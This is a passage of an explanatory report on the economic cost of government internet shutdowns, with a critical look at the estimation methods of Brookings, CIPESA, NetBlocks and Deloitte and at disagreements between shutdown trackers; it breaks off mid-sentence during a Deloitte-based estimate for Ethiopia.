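# The cost of internet shutdowns, whether it restrains governments, and what it implies for shutting down AI

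## What counts as an internet shutdown, and why people put a price on it

An internet shutdown is a government-ordered cut or severe restriction of access to the internet or to particular online services. Governments order shutdowns during protests, elections and wars, and some order them during school exams to stop cheating. *The Dictators' Digital Dilemma* (Howard, Agarwal and Hussain, 2011) traces the practice back to December 1995, when German prosecutors told the online service CompuServe to block sexual material. CompuServe could not single out its 220,000 German subscribers, so it blocked the material for all four million worldwide. The best-known case came in January 2011, when Egypt's government disconnected most of the country for about five days during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak. Shutdowns have since become routine, and *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*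 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the campaign group Access Now, counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025.

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, produced an early estimate of what the Egyptian shutdown cost. They already held data on Egypt's telecoms sector because the government had asked them to review it, and they put the operators' lost revenue at $18 million a day, or about $90 million in all. In Brookings' *From Arab Spring to Cheating Students in India* (2016), the transcript of a think-tank event, Taylor Reynolds, who worked on the figure, recalled that it spread widely because people wanted some way to measure the loss. Economists, campaigners and companies have estimated the cost of shutdowns ever since, partly in the hope that a visible cost would deter governments. Whether it would is now also a question for AI, since a government that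 halts an AI service takes away something its economy uses.

### The forms, and how operators carry out an order

A shutdown can be national or regional, covering a state, a district or a town. Either kind can take down every connection or only the mobile networks. A service block cuts off particular apps or sites, such as WhatsApp or X, while the rest of the internet keeps working. Throttling means slowing connections on purpose, sometimes until most services are unusable.

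*Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016) sorts 81 shutdowns from the year to June 2016 along roughly these lines, but has no separate class for throttling. It counts 36 national cuts of the whole internet, 22 regional cuts of mobile service, 14 national service blocks, seven regional cuts of the whole internet, one national cut of mobile service and one regional service block.

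The form of a shutdown affects its price because some forms last much longer than others. In the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), 83.1% of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, while the service blocks still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. A daily cost estimate that is reasonable for a one-day blackout makes little sense for a three-year block, because most users will have found another app by then.

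Governments mostly carry out shutdowns through the companies that run the networks. In March 2015 Pakistan's authorities told all mobile operators to switch off service within five kilometres of a national parade. In May 2016 a Brazilian judge ordered five wireless operators to block WhatsApp. Uganda's regulator sent its order to operators during the February 2016 election, and one of them, MTN, published it, so outsiders could see who gave the order, which they rarely can.

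The operator's method depends on the form of shutdown. To cut a network off entirely, the operator can withdraw the routing announcements that other networks use to send traffic there, or leave them up and discard the traffic when it arrives. To block a service, operators refuse traffic to its addresses or tamper with the domain name system, which translates site names into addresses. Operators in Myanmar have used both blocking methods since the 2021 coup. Throttling requires equipment that inspects or sorts traffic and slows the chosen kinds.

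Operators do not always comply promptly or completely. According to Howard and colleagues, the first large provider in Egypt received its order on a Friday, but its engineers did not act until Saturday. Another provider, Noor, kept its connection when the others were disconnected. In *Political and Economic Implications of Authoritarian Control of the Internet*, Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues reject the usual explanation, which is that Noor served the stock exchange.

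### The rulers' dilemma and the hope of deterrence

A ruler facing unrest has a reason to cut the network, because opponents organise on it, but commerce and much of the government's own work also depend on it. Howard and colleagues concluded that authoritarian regimes "cannot block Internet access for extended periods" because of the economic damage and international pressure. They added that Egypt's shutdown crippled government agencies and drew people into the streets to find out what was going on.

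The idea of a "dictator's dilemma" is older than the Arab uprisings. Waging Nonviolence's *The political costs of clamping down on the internet* (2011) credits the term to Christopher Kedzie, who expected cutting access to become more damaging as networks became more important. *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* traces the digital version to writing from 2008 and 2010, and describes models in which a ruler picks the level of restriction that best balances control against loss.

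The 2011 paper is weak evidence that cost restrains governments. It rests on a database of 606 incidents in 99 countries, defined broadly enough to include the arrest of two people in Pittsburgh who had tweeted the positions of police. Howard and colleagues recorded who interfered, how and why, but did not estimate the extent to which economic losses shortened any particular shutdown. Later cases also cast doubt on the claim about extended periods. The longest national shutdown in the Internet Society's data for 2019 to 2025 lasted 102 days, and the regional shutdown in Tigray, during Ethiopia's civil war, lasted about 819 days.

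Campaigners reasoned that if cost weighs on rulers, publishing the cost should make them hesitate. On 10 December 2018, the monitoring group NetBlocks launched the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), an online calculator, with help from the Internet Society. In the NetBlocks launch statement (2018), one of its advocacy managers hoped the tool would "make governments think twice before threatening internet freedom". Its founder, Alp Toker, told Index on Censorship's *NetBlocks tool tracks cost of internet shutdowns* (2018) that traditional free-speech advocacy often fell short "but financial figures make authorities listen".

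A published cost figure can influence a ruler's decision only if the ruler had underestimated the loss or if the figure persuades someone else who can apply pressure, and the dilemma itself establishes neither condition. Campaigners had both possibilities in mind. At the Brookings event, Kath Cummins of the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies and rights groups, wanted governments to view shutdowns through an economic lens instead of a "security lens". Reynolds thought Egypt's communications ministry had understood the harm and that the decision "must have come from somewhere else", so the people to persuade were economic ministers and heads of government. NetBlocks also hoped citizens would use the figures to press their rulers.

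In the launch material's examples, a Sri Lankan social media users' union based a national campaign on an estimate of $30 million, and letters to Ethiopian officials cited a loss of 3.5 million birr. The material does not report that either figure led a government to change course.

### The facts an estimate needs

Every method of pricing a shutdown starts from a description of the event: when it started and ended, the area it covered, how many people it affected, which services they lost, and what still worked. But first, someone has to establish that a government ordered it. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) compared 219 national shutdowns over four years with 714 national outages that no government had ordered, so an unexplained drop in traffic is weak evidence of an order on its own. A denial is also weak evidence that there was no order. During protests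 in Kenya in 2024, providers blamed undersea cables for what the Internet Society considers a likely shutdown. In Cameroon in 2025, operators blamed a fault at a cable landing station, while activists alleged an order.

How a tracker records start and end times can throw a cost estimate off by a large factor. Access Now's *Shutdown Tracker Optimization Project (STOP)* (2023) counts a shutdown of a few hours as one day, so multiplying its duration by a daily cost prices a four-hour cut as if it lasted 24 hours. The error can be larger for repeated cuts. If a government cuts the internet for four hours every morning from Monday to Friday for two weeks, and a tracker merges the cuts into one event, the record shows 12 days, or 288 hours, for cuts that lasted 40 hours in total.

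The cost of a shutdown also depends on the time of day. Cheek, Bischof and colleagues (2026) found in *Gaps in the Record* that about half of national shutdowns fall between 4 and 8 in the morning. Less business happens at 5 a.m. than at noon, so spreading a year's GDP evenly over its hours tends to overestimate the cost of these shutdowns.

Cost estimates can misjudge both the area and the number of people a shutdown affects. In July 2023 Access Now recorded a national, full-network shutdown in Senegal. Cheek and colleagues found that traffic on two operators, Sudatel and Tigo, had fallen to almost nothing, while the largest network, Sonatel, was largely unaffected. An estimate based on Access Now's label would count all of the country's online activity as lost, even though the shutdown affected only some customers. For regional shutdowns, West scaled the national loss by the share of the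 population living in the area, which assumes that residents of business and farming districts lose the same amount. Shutdowns can also cause losses abroad. Egyptian call centres handled about a third of Vodafone New Zealand's customer service in 2011, so New Zealanders lost their helpline when Egypt went offline.

Estimates of a shutdown's cost can leave out some of the services lost. Uganda's 2016 shutdown also stopped mobile banking for four days, and Deji Olukotun of Access Now pointed out at the Brookings event that West's estimate had omitted this. Olukotun put the money moving over that network at up to $23 million a day. But much of that money may have been paid later, so adding the full amount to the estimate would overstate the loss.

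People who estimate the cost of a shutdown probably overlook what still works more often than any other input. Ugandans downloaded over a million virtual private network apps, which route traffic around a block. Text messages may survive a cut in data service. Some countries also keep a domestic network running when they cut international connections, so local sites still work. Each of these makes the real loss smaller than the term "internet shutdown" suggests, and outside measurement rarely captures by how much.

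### Iran in 2026: when the instruments disagree

Even the basic facts of a shutdown can be hard to establish, as in Iran. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured two national shutdowns, from 8 to 25 January and from 1 March to 26 May. It compared three kinds of evidence: routing announcements, daily scans that count the devices answering from Iranian addresses, and test signals the researchers sent from five cities abroad.

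Both cuts barely showed in the routing data, so a monitor that relied on it alone would have missed them. Throughout both, Iranian networks kept announcing 80 to 88% of their allocated address blocks to the rest of the internet, which is the normal level. During Iran's 2019 shutdown, that share had fallen from 85.1% to 54.7% because operators withdrew the announcements. By 2022, the state company that runs Iran's international gateway was instead leaving the announcements in place and silently discarding the traffic.

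The device counts fell when each cut began but were unreliable afterwards, because equipment at the gateway was generating fake replies, even from addresses that no device can hold. During the second shutdown the count fell to roughly 11,000, about 1% of the 935,000 counted before the January cut. Fake replies then produced two rises: the count grew sevenfold between early April and 19 May, and after the shutdown ended it settled at 3.6 times its old level. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's test signals showed no recovery until 26 May, when the response changed within about 18 hours in all five cities. An economist who used the device counts to scale the daily loss would have lowered the estimates for April and May to reflect a recovery that had not happened.

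None of the three methods could observe Iran's domestic network, which is designed to keep government and critical services running inside the country during a shutdown. A 99% fall in devices visible from abroad therefore doesn't measure how much less Iranians could do online.

Sources also disagree about the dates. Some start the second cut on 28 February instead of 1 March, which adds one day to 86 and hardly affects a total. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found signs of partial enforcement on 28 February, when about four times the usual number of devices went silent, and full enforcement on 1 March. The Internet Society's dates differ much more. In August 2026 it described a single national shutdown that began on 8 January and was still under way. Counting the two cuts separately gives 103 days. Treating them as one shutdown gives 138 days if it ended on 26 May, or 205 if it continued to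 1 August. Using 205 days instead of 103 would double any estimate that assumes a fixed cost per day.

The gap may arise partly because the sources define the end of a shutdown differently. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka date the restoration from an abrupt change in reachability, but most of the addresses they tested still did not respond afterwards. Under the Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology*, a shutdown ends only when traffic is back to at least 80% of its earlier level.

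### Why trackers disagree about the number

Access Now's yearly totals for 2019 to 2025, reproduced in *Stitching The Internet's Blindspots* (Künzig and Vollhardt, 2026), add up to 1,704 shutdowns. The Internet Society's tracker, Pulse, lists 916 for the same period, according to *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* (Mitchell). A third widely used list comes from Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a measurement project at Georgia Tech. The three lists use different tests to decide which events to include.

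| List | What it covers | Test for inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Access Now | Full cuts, throttling and blocks of two-way communication platforms, including those by foreign armies and other non-government actors | Longer than one hour |
| Pulse (Internet Society) | National and regional cuts; service blocks only if they are national and hit one of the country's top ten services | Deliberate, and affects a significant group of people |
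| IODA (Bischof and colleagues) | Large losses of connection from any cause; no service blocks | A prolonged drop in two signals, or in one signal with outside confirmation |

Differences in coverage alone make the trackers disagree. Access Now lists one shutdown in the United States in 2025, while Pulse lists none in North America in any year. IODA's list misses shutdowns that leave the underlying network running. Cheek and colleagues found 73 national shutdowns in Access Now's records from 2022 to 2024 that were absent from IODA's list. Some were wartime failures too gradual to trigger an alert, some hit only a few operators, and some blocked traffic at a level that does not show up in IODA's signals. A few were visible in IODA's data, but the team had not yet written them up.

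Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the rules for merging several cuts into one shutdown. Under its 2023 rules, Access Now counted Indian cuts one by one, since each may have been ordered separately, but counted a whole season of exam cuts in Iraq or Syria as one shutdown. For cuts with no particular trigger, it counted a new shutdown if service had been back for 24 hours. Pulse publishes no merging rule, but judging by its figures, it seems to split exam seasons up. It lists 59 exam-related shutdowns for 2025, mostly in a group of countries that includes Algeria, Iraq and Syria, while Access Now lists 11 shutdowns of every kind in those three. The same cuts can therefore make a country look like a frequent offender in one list and an occasional one in another.

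Counts also depend on how trackers treat overlapping and long-running restrictions. Access Now records a block as a single entry even if the government adds services or widens its area partway through. Blocks that run past New Year can count in the year they began or in every year they were active. Surfshark, a company that sells tools for getting round blocks, reported 81 new restrictions in 2025 and 47 already in force, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). Its figure for the year is 81 or 128, depending on whether the older restrictions are included, and both are far below Access Now's 313.

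The lists also change after publication. Access Now first reported 283 shutdowns for 2023 and now counts 289. Its *#KeepItOn* notice of May 2024 announced revised counting rules and additions to earlier years. Anyone adding up costs across a list should record the date of the copy they used, and should check whether repeated cuts appear as one line or many before multiplying by a number of days.

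## Pricing a shutdown from the size of the digital economy

The quickest way to price a shutdown is to look up how much of a country's output depends on the internet and assume that the country loses this output while the internet is off. *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2018), by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, summarises the reasoning: if the internet contributes x to the economy, cutting it off costs x. The OECD's figure for Egypt, West's study for Brookings and the NetBlocks calculator all start from this idea but differ on what x should include.

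The OECD used a small x, since its $90 million estimate covered only the blocked phone and internet services, which made up roughly 3 to 4% of Egypt's output, according to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011). The OECD called the figure a minimum. It left out business lost in other sectors, such as e-commerce, tourism and call centres, according to CIPESA's *OECD estimates economic impact of shutting down internet and mobile phone services* (2011). The OECD also warned that Egypt would find it harder to attract foreign companies afterwards. It thought this long-term loss could be larger than the $90 million, but did not price it.

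A figure this narrow could be checked against operators' accounts. But some of the revenue may have been delayed rather than lost, since a customer who can't use prepaid credit for five days still has it afterward.

### West's six formulas

West widened x from the telecoms sector to the digital economy share, the percentage of a country's GDP that comes from internet-based activity. The study uses a separate formula for each of six forms of shutdown.

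| Form of shutdown | Direct loss |
|---|---|
| National, whole internet | GDP × days/365 × digital economy share |
| Regional, whole internet | GDP × days/365 × digital economy share × share of population affected |
| National, mobile only | GDP × days/365 × digital economy share × mobile subscription rate |
| Regional, mobile only | GDP × days/365 × digital economy share × share of population affected × mobile subscription rate |
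| National service block | GDP × days/365 × 0.23% |
| Regional service block | GDP × days/365 × 0.23% × share of population affected |

West then added a multiplier to each direct loss to cover the resulting losses elsewhere in the economy. The multiplier appears twice in the printed formula for regional mobile cuts, which looks like an editing slip.

West took GDP for 2014 and mobile subscription rates from the World Bank, and built the list of shutdowns from web searches, English-language news and campaigners' records. The digital economy's shares of GDP were projections for 2016 that the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had made in 2012 for the G-20, a group of large economies. They ranged from 1.5% in Indonesia to 12.4% in the United Kingdom. For countries outside the G-20, West used BCG's average for developing nations, 4.9%.

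The 0.23% figure for service blocks came from *The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Oh, 2016), which estimated what free online services are worth to Americans. The 1.54 multiplier came from *Economic Value of the Advertising-Supported Internet Ecosystem* (Deighton and Quelch, 2009), a study of the American internet industry.

With these inputs, West estimated that the 81 shutdowns cost at least $2.4 billion. The study lists 19 countries, but Syria appears twice, once for areas held by the Islamic State group and once for the rest. India accounted for $968 million, or 40% of the total, including $190 million from one mobile shutdown in the Rohtak area in February 2016. Saudi Arabia came next with $465 million, followed by Morocco with $320 million, Iraq with $210 million and Brazil with $116 million. North Korea had the lowest cost, about $314,000. The table gives West's totals for each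 form of shutdown and the average cost per day calculated from them.

| Form of shutdown | Total days | Total cost | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| National service block | 272.75 | $1,040.7m | $3.8m |
| Regional, mobile only | 65.97 | $934.6m | $14.2m |
| National, whole internet | 19.70 | $294.9m | $15.0m |
| Regional, whole internet | 363.45 | $91.5m | $0.3m |
| National, mobile only | 1 | $60.9m | $60.9m |
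| Regional service block | 30 | $8.5m | $0.3m |

### Reproducing the published figures

West's wording leaves one step unclear. Each formula ends with "+ the multiplier effect", which a reader could take to mean multiplying the direct loss by 1.54. West actually added 1.54 times the direct loss to the direct loss itself, so the total is 2.54 times the direct loss. Iraq is a convenient test, because all its shutdowns were national cuts of the whole internet:

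$223.5 billion × 2.75/365 × 4.9% × 2.54 = $209.6 million

This matches the published figure to within about $8,000. Multiplying by 1.54 instead would give $127 million. Morocco, where the only entry is a service block, also comes out right:

$110.0 billion × 182/365 × 0.23% × 2.54 = $320.5 million

The source of the multiplier confirms this reading. Deighton and Quelch assumed that each internet job supports 1.54 further jobs, so from 1.2 million direct jobs they calculated a total of 3.05 million, or 2.54 times as many.

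Readers can also check the GDP inputs against the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2014* (2016). Its February 2016 figures reproduce West's results for five countries almost exactly.

| Country | 2014 GDP | Days | Percentage of GDP | Recalculated cost | West's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | $223,508m | 2.75 | 4.9% | $209.59m | $209.58m |
| Morocco | $110,009m | 182 | 0.23% | $320.46m | $320.46m |
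| Bangladesh | $172,887m | 25 | 0.23% | $69.18m | $69.18m |
| Algeria | $213,518m | 6 | 0.23% | $20.50m | $20.50m |
| Vietnam | $186,205m | 4 | 0.23% | $11.92m | $11.92m |

The same arithmetic shows two small inconsistencies elsewhere. West lists five days of shutdowns for Brazil, but the $116 million cost is about three times the $39 million given for a one-day block of WhatsApp in May 2016. The country figures also add up to the overall total of 753 days only if Brazil has three. Saudi Arabia's cost implies a GDP of about $646 billion, roughly $100 billion below its 2014 level, so West may have used the 2015 figure. With 2014 GDP, the Saudi block would have cost around $540 million instead of $465 million.

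So the published numbers follow from the formulas, with minor exceptions. The study is much weaker on whether the formulas describe what a country loses.

### Does the activity stop, and does it stay lost?

West assumed that a national shutdown stops all of a country's digital activity. But BCG's internet economy includes online retailing, sales of internet-related devices, investment in IT and telecoms, and internet-related government spending, according to Consultancy.uk's *BCG: UK internet economy the largest of the G-20*. Much of this continues during a shutdown. For example, a ministry that has ordered new servers will still pay for them, and shops can still sell phones.

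West also assumed that none of the lost activity comes back. In practice, people postpone some purchases and payments until after a shutdown, which economists call catch-up. The amount of catch-up presumably depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Iraq's 2.75 days were the sum of 22 separate cuts, which averaged three hours each and which news reports at the time linked to school exams. At 2.54 times the direct loss, each three-hour cut cost Iraq about $9.5 million, but someone who wanted to order a fridge online during one of them could have ordered it later the same day.

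The assumption can also make the estimate too low. A factory that orders parts by email, or a hospital that looks up records online, may lose output that BCG never counted as part of the internet economy. The digital economy share is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the loss. It measures internet-related spending, which is only loosely related to the output a country loses in an afternoon without the internet.

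Another problem with using a normal day's GDP is that shutdowns do not happen at random, as the Internet Society's *NetLoss Calculator Methodology* (2025) points out. Governments often order them during unrest, when shops may be shut and people may be staying at home anyway. West's formulas count the full normal-day value of digital activity as a cost of the shutdown, including whatever the unrest had already stopped.

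None of this can be settled with this method, because West never compared a country's output during a shutdown with what it would have been otherwise. *Digital disasters*, a working paper on breaks in undersea cables, describes existing assessments of this kind as "largely accounting exercises". They calculate what would be at stake if everything stopped, so the reader has to judge how much actually stopped.

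### One average for nearly every country

In principle, the digital economy share varies more between countries than any other input, and West had almost no country-level data for it. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Turkey are in the G-20, but West's totals by form show that all their shutdowns were service blocks, which do not use the share. India is therefore the only country with a cut of the whole internet or of mobile service for which West could use a national figure, 5.6%. For the other countries with such cuts, from Pakistan to Chad, the method uses a default of 4.9%.

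That average comes from a study of large economies such as China, India and Mexico. It is a poor guide to countries where few people are online, and probably too high for many of them. CIPESA, a digital policy organisation that works on East and Southern Africa, reported in 2017 that 25% of people in Cameroon used the internet, compared with 4.4% in Niger. West's formula for a national cut would give both countries the same loss as a percentage of GDP.

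The mobile formulas scale the loss by the rate of mobile subscriptions, so in a country with 75 subscriptions per 100 people, the estimated cost of a mobile cut is 75% of the cost of cutting the whole internet. This can overstate the loss, because many subscribers use their phones only for calls and offices with fixed lines can keep working. Many countries also have more subscriptions than people, so unless the rate is capped at 100%, the estimated cost of cutting mobile service is higher than that of cutting everything.

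### A multiplier borrowed from American jobs

Knock-on losses from the multiplier make up $1.54 of every $2.54 in West's estimate, so without it the $2.4 billion total would be about $960 million. The evidence for the multiplier is weak. West wrote that Quelch had documented the effect, but Deighton and Quelch did not measure it for the internet. They called it a "reasonable assumption" that internet jobs support other jobs at the same rate as other business services. Their study used American data for 2007, and was paid for by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body with an interest in showing the sector's importance.

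The figure also changes meaning from one study to the next. It began as a ratio between jobs. Deighton and Quelch then applied it to money, saying that $175 billion of direct value would become $444 billion if the same multiplier held. West applied it to lost output in countries such as Iraq and Pakistan, where supply chains are very different from those of American internet companies. A jobs ratio describes an economy that has had years to develop around an industry, so it doesn't follow that a courier firm loses $1.54 of output for every dollar its online customers fail to spend during a three-hour shutdown.

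Adding a multiplier to cover losses at suppliers probably also counts part of their output twice. BCG measured the internet economy by adding up spending, and the price of a finished product already includes what the seller paid its suppliers.

These choices can change the estimate for Iraq about tenfold. The published cost is $209.6 million, and removing the multiplier reduces it to $82.5 million. If Iraqis also caught up on three quarters of their postponed activity, which seems plausible for three-hour cuts, the loss would be about $21 million. The three-quarters figure is a guess, as is West's assumption that they caught up on none of it.

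West called the total conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity and damage to business confidence. The point about confidence is fair, but adding lost tax revenue to a GDP loss would count the same money twice, because governments collect tax out of the output West had already counted.

### Why service blocks became the costliest form

West estimates that national blocks on services such as apps cost $1.04 billion, while national shutdowns of the whole internet cost $295 million. The blocks cost more in total even though the formula prices a day of full shutdown at about 21 times a day of service blocking in a country with a digital economy share of 4.9%.

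Duration explains this. National shutdowns of the whole internet lasted about 13 hours on average, while two service blocks, in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, lasted a combined 227 days. Those two blocks cost $786 million, three quarters of the total for that type of shutdown. Morocco's block cost only $1.8 million a day, but over 182 days it cost as much as eight and a half days without any internet.

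Those 182 days run from 1 January 2016, when the block began, to 30 June, when West's study period ended. The Saudi figure of 45 days probably also stops at the end of the study period, since it is roughly the time from mid-May to the end of June. The ranking of the different forms therefore depends partly on West's choice of end date. If the study period had been three months longer and Morocco's block had continued, the block's estimated cost would have been about 50% higher, while the estimate for Iraq's exam cuts would have stayed the same.

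The 0.23% is harder to defend than the 4.9%. West described it as the amount that free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia added to GDP. But Brynjolfsson and Oh were estimating consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it, and their main point was that GDP does not measure it. They inferred it from the time Americans spent online. Presenting the result as lost GDP is a mistake, and multiplying it by 2.54 adds to the error, because a person's enjoyment of a free video has no suppliers who lose business when it stops.

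The 0.23% figure is the average amount by which the value of free services grew each year between 2002 and 2011, not their total value. Nine years of such gains would add up to about 2% of GDP, so West's rate would be far too low for a country that lost every free service, even as a measure of consumer surplus. Morocco lost much less, because it blocked internet calls in apps such as Skype and WhatsApp while search engines, maps and online video kept working. The same rate could easily be too high for a block this narrow. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

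The estimate has changed considerably between versions. In an earlier paper with the same title, Brynjolfsson and Oh put the yearly gain at 0.74% of GDP for 2007 to 2011. In the version that Brynjolfsson, Kim and Oh published in 2023, it is 0.29% for 2002 to 2011. Using 0.74% would have raised West's cost estimate for national service blocks from $1.04 billion to about $3.3 billion, more than the published total for all 81 shutdowns.

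It is uncertain whether blocking internet calls raises or lowers GDP. According to local news reports, Saudi Arabia blocked them mainly because telecoms operators were losing revenue. If people switch to paid phone calls, measured GDP could rise, because it includes paid calls but not free ones, even though callers are worse off and some small businesses lose customers abroad. West's $465 million for Saudi Arabia is better read as a very rough guess at the harm to users than as a loss of national income.

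### What CIPESA changed for sub-Saharan Africa

In September 2017 CIPESA published a framework of its own for sub-Saharan Africa. Its researchers objected that earlier studies depended on measures such as connection speed and e-commerce as a percentage of GDP. These can be misleading where much business is informal, and where people use mobile money and shared internet access points. They also thought that the damage continues after the connection returns, because a shutdown disrupts supply chains and makes investors wary. The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017) sets out the resulting formula, which adds three amounts together:

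- The GDP lost directly, based on the contribution of internet services to GDP and the length of the shutdown.
- The savings that businesses lose by working offline. CIPESA estimated how many businesses a shutdown takes offline and how much they save by working online, and multiplied the result by an "internet confidence deprivation ratio".
- The effect on the country's risk profile, meaning the extra return that investors demand for putting money into a riskier place.

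*Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a training guide from Advocacy Assembly, bases the first step for a service block on the blocked service's contribution to the internet economy. This is better in principle than applying 0.23% to every block, but it requires data on the value of individual services, which few countries have.

The third amount puts a price on the OECD's old worry about foreign companies. Investors may well charge more to lend to a country that switches off its networks, but the estimator has to choose how much more. The guide calls this input a "disruption markup" and says CIPESA relied on estimates for indirect costs because there was little evidence. The formula also can't separate the effect of the shutdown from the effect of the protests or fighting that led to it, which will usually have worried investors as well. It is reasonable to believe that losses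 outlast a shutdown, but this is an assumption in CIPESA's framework, so the totals can't be used as evidence for it.

CIPESA applied the framework to ten countries. Its *Report Launch* (2017) gives the combined cost since 2015 as "up to" $237 million, while Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies* gives at least $235 million. The shutdowns lasted 236 days in total, so the average cost was about $1 million a day. The Register reports $132 million for Ethiopia, which had 36 days of national and regional cuts and seven days of social media blocks. Cameroon's 93-day regional shutdown cost much less, $39 million. *Government internet shutdowns cost Africa dear* (2017), a news agency report on the same study, gives $123 million for Ethiopia and $38 million for Cameroon. CIPESA also estimated that a shutdown in Kenya, one of the region's more advanced economies,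 would cost $6.3 million a day.

The framework was created partly to account for informal business, but how far it does so is less clear. Quartz reports that it covers losses in the informal economy, but none of the three amounts measures them directly. In 2018, CIPIT cited an estimate that official statistics miss an average of 38% of economic activity in 49 African countries, and argued that shutdown costs should include the missing activity. Including it would raise a loss based on official GDP by about 60% if the 38% is a share of all activity, or by 38% if it is a percentage of official GDP.

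Both adjustments assume that informal traders depend on the internet as much as registered firms do, and CIPIT's evidence on this is confusing. CIPIT reports that in poorer countries more internet use goes with a smaller informal economy, then restates the finding as nearly the opposite, that informal activity grows faster when more people go online. Informal traders clearly lose sales in a shutdown, particularly if they sell through WhatsApp or take mobile payments, but adding a standard percentage to GDP doesn't show how much they lose.

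### How COST combines the two methods

COST, the NetBlocks calculator, estimates the cost of a shutdown after the user selects a country, a type of shutdown and a duration. The tool draws on CIPESA's framework for sub-Saharan countries and on West's for others, using data from the World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union, Eurostat and the US Census. Comparing its results for Ethiopia and Egypt, for example, therefore means comparing CIPESA's formula, which includes a charge for investor risk, with West's, which has a multiplier.

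The tool does not estimate the cost of regional shutdowns, according to Advocacy Assembly, so users have to scale down the national result themselves. The yearly global totals in the press, such as $9.01 billion for 2023, are sums of many such calculations. NetBlocks itself calls the results "rough estimates".

NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) page lists a November 2021 update to 2020 data on GDP, population and technology. Outside the G-20 and sub-Saharan Africa, COST now estimates each country's digital economy share from indicators of its technology use. This should be better than assuming 4.9% for all of them, although the page doesn't give the calculation.

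The same update introduced annual escalators, which are fixed percentage increases to inputs that NetBlocks could not easily replace. NetBlocks raises digital economy shares for G-20 countries by 10% a year from the date of publication, and figures from an annex to CIPESA's report by 20% a year. It gives no evidence for either rate on the page. Some increase is sensible, since economies do become more digital, but fixed rates compound quickly. At 20% a year, CIPESA's figures would double in about four years and reach five times their original level by late 2026.

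For G-20 countries, the escalator applies to the digital economy's share of GDP, which cannot grow forever. The United Kingdom's share was 12.4% in West's study, and it would pass 32% in 2026 if it grew by 10% a year from 2016. If COST also keeps West's factor of 2.54, it would then estimate that a national shutdown reduces British GDP by about 82% for as long as it lasts.

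## Pricing a shutdown from statistical links between connectivity and growth

West's formula assumes that a country loses its whole digital economy while the internet is off. Another method uses statistics to estimate how much GDP changes when connectivity does. The estimate is often an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP associated with a one per cent change in something else, such as data use. The consulting firm Deloitte priced shutdowns this way in 2016, using studies of what connectivity adds to growth. NetLoss, the Internet Society's online calculator, instead uses a statistical model of shutdowns.

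### Deloitte's four steps

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) arrives at a daily loss as follows:

1. Start with mobile data. An earlier Deloitte study covered 14 countries from 2005 to 2010. It found that when data use per 3G (mobile internet) connection doubled, GDP per head grew 0.5 percentage points faster a year on average. The effect ranged from 0.03 to 1.42 points between countries.
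2. Turn the gain into a loss. Deloitte assumed that a year without any mobile data would cost as much as doubling it would add. It divided this by 365 and multiplied it by GDP per head to get a daily loss in dollars.
3. Add fixed connections. A study of 38 countries had found an elasticity of GDP of 0.088 for fixed lines and about 0.06 for mobile lines. Deloitte multiplied the mobile loss by the ratio of the two, roughly 1.5, and adjusted it for how common fixed broadband was in each country.
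4. Add the two losses and average them within three groups. Deloitte ranked 96 countries by the percentage of people online, called the top 30% high-connectivity, the next 40% medium and the rest low, and placed the 14 countries in these groups.

The losses in the table are per 10 million people per day.

| Connectivity | People online | Average GDP per head | Mobile loss | Fixed loss | Total loss |
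|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Over 79% | $43,500 | $8.8m | $14.8m | $23.6m |
| Medium | 49–79% | $16,500 | $3.5m | $3.1m | $6.6m |
| Low | Under 49% | $6,000 | $0.4m | $0.2m | $0.6m |

Deloitte illustrated the results with three example countries. A high-connectivity country of 60 million people with a GDP per head of $45,000 would lose about $141 million a day, or 1.9% of daily GDP. A medium-connectivity country of 30 million people with a GDP per head of $25,000 would lose about $20 million a day, or 1%. A low-connectivity country of 40 million people with a GDP per head of $6,000 would lose about $3 million a day, or 0.4%.

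These percentages are easy to misread. The $20 million loss is based on the rate of $6.6 million per 10 million people, but the example country is much richer than the average for its group. In a country with the group's average income, the same rate is about 1.5% of daily GDP. Global Network Initiative's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* (2016), which announced the study, nevertheless gives 1.9%, 1% and 0.4% as the losses of an average country in each group.

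It also describes the 1.9% as a minimum, although Deloitte had warned that its own estimates may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the elasticities came from changes over much longer periods.

Facebook commissioned the study and had an interest in a high figure, since governments often block its services. But Deloitte published the lowest of its three sets of estimates. One of the other two, based on national accounts data on internet-related spending, put losses at $45 million for the high group and $2.2 million for the low group. The other, based on the effect of broadband penetration (the proportion of people with a connection), put them at $75.2 million and $10.5 million. For the low group, the highest estimate was more than 17 times the lowest, so the result depended heavily on the choice of approach.

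### Rescaling the averages for Ethiopia

Ethiopia's government was imposing a shutdown when the study came out in October 2016. The Global Network Initiative used Deloitte's results to estimate the cost at just under half a million dollars a day, for a country of 94 million people with a GDP per head of $505.

Someone who took $0.6 million per 10 million people straight from Deloitte's table would get $5.6 million a day instead. That is about 12 times too high, because the low-connectivity average comes from Mexico, South Africa and India, which are all much richer than Ethiopia. Adjusting for income gives a figure that matches the published one:

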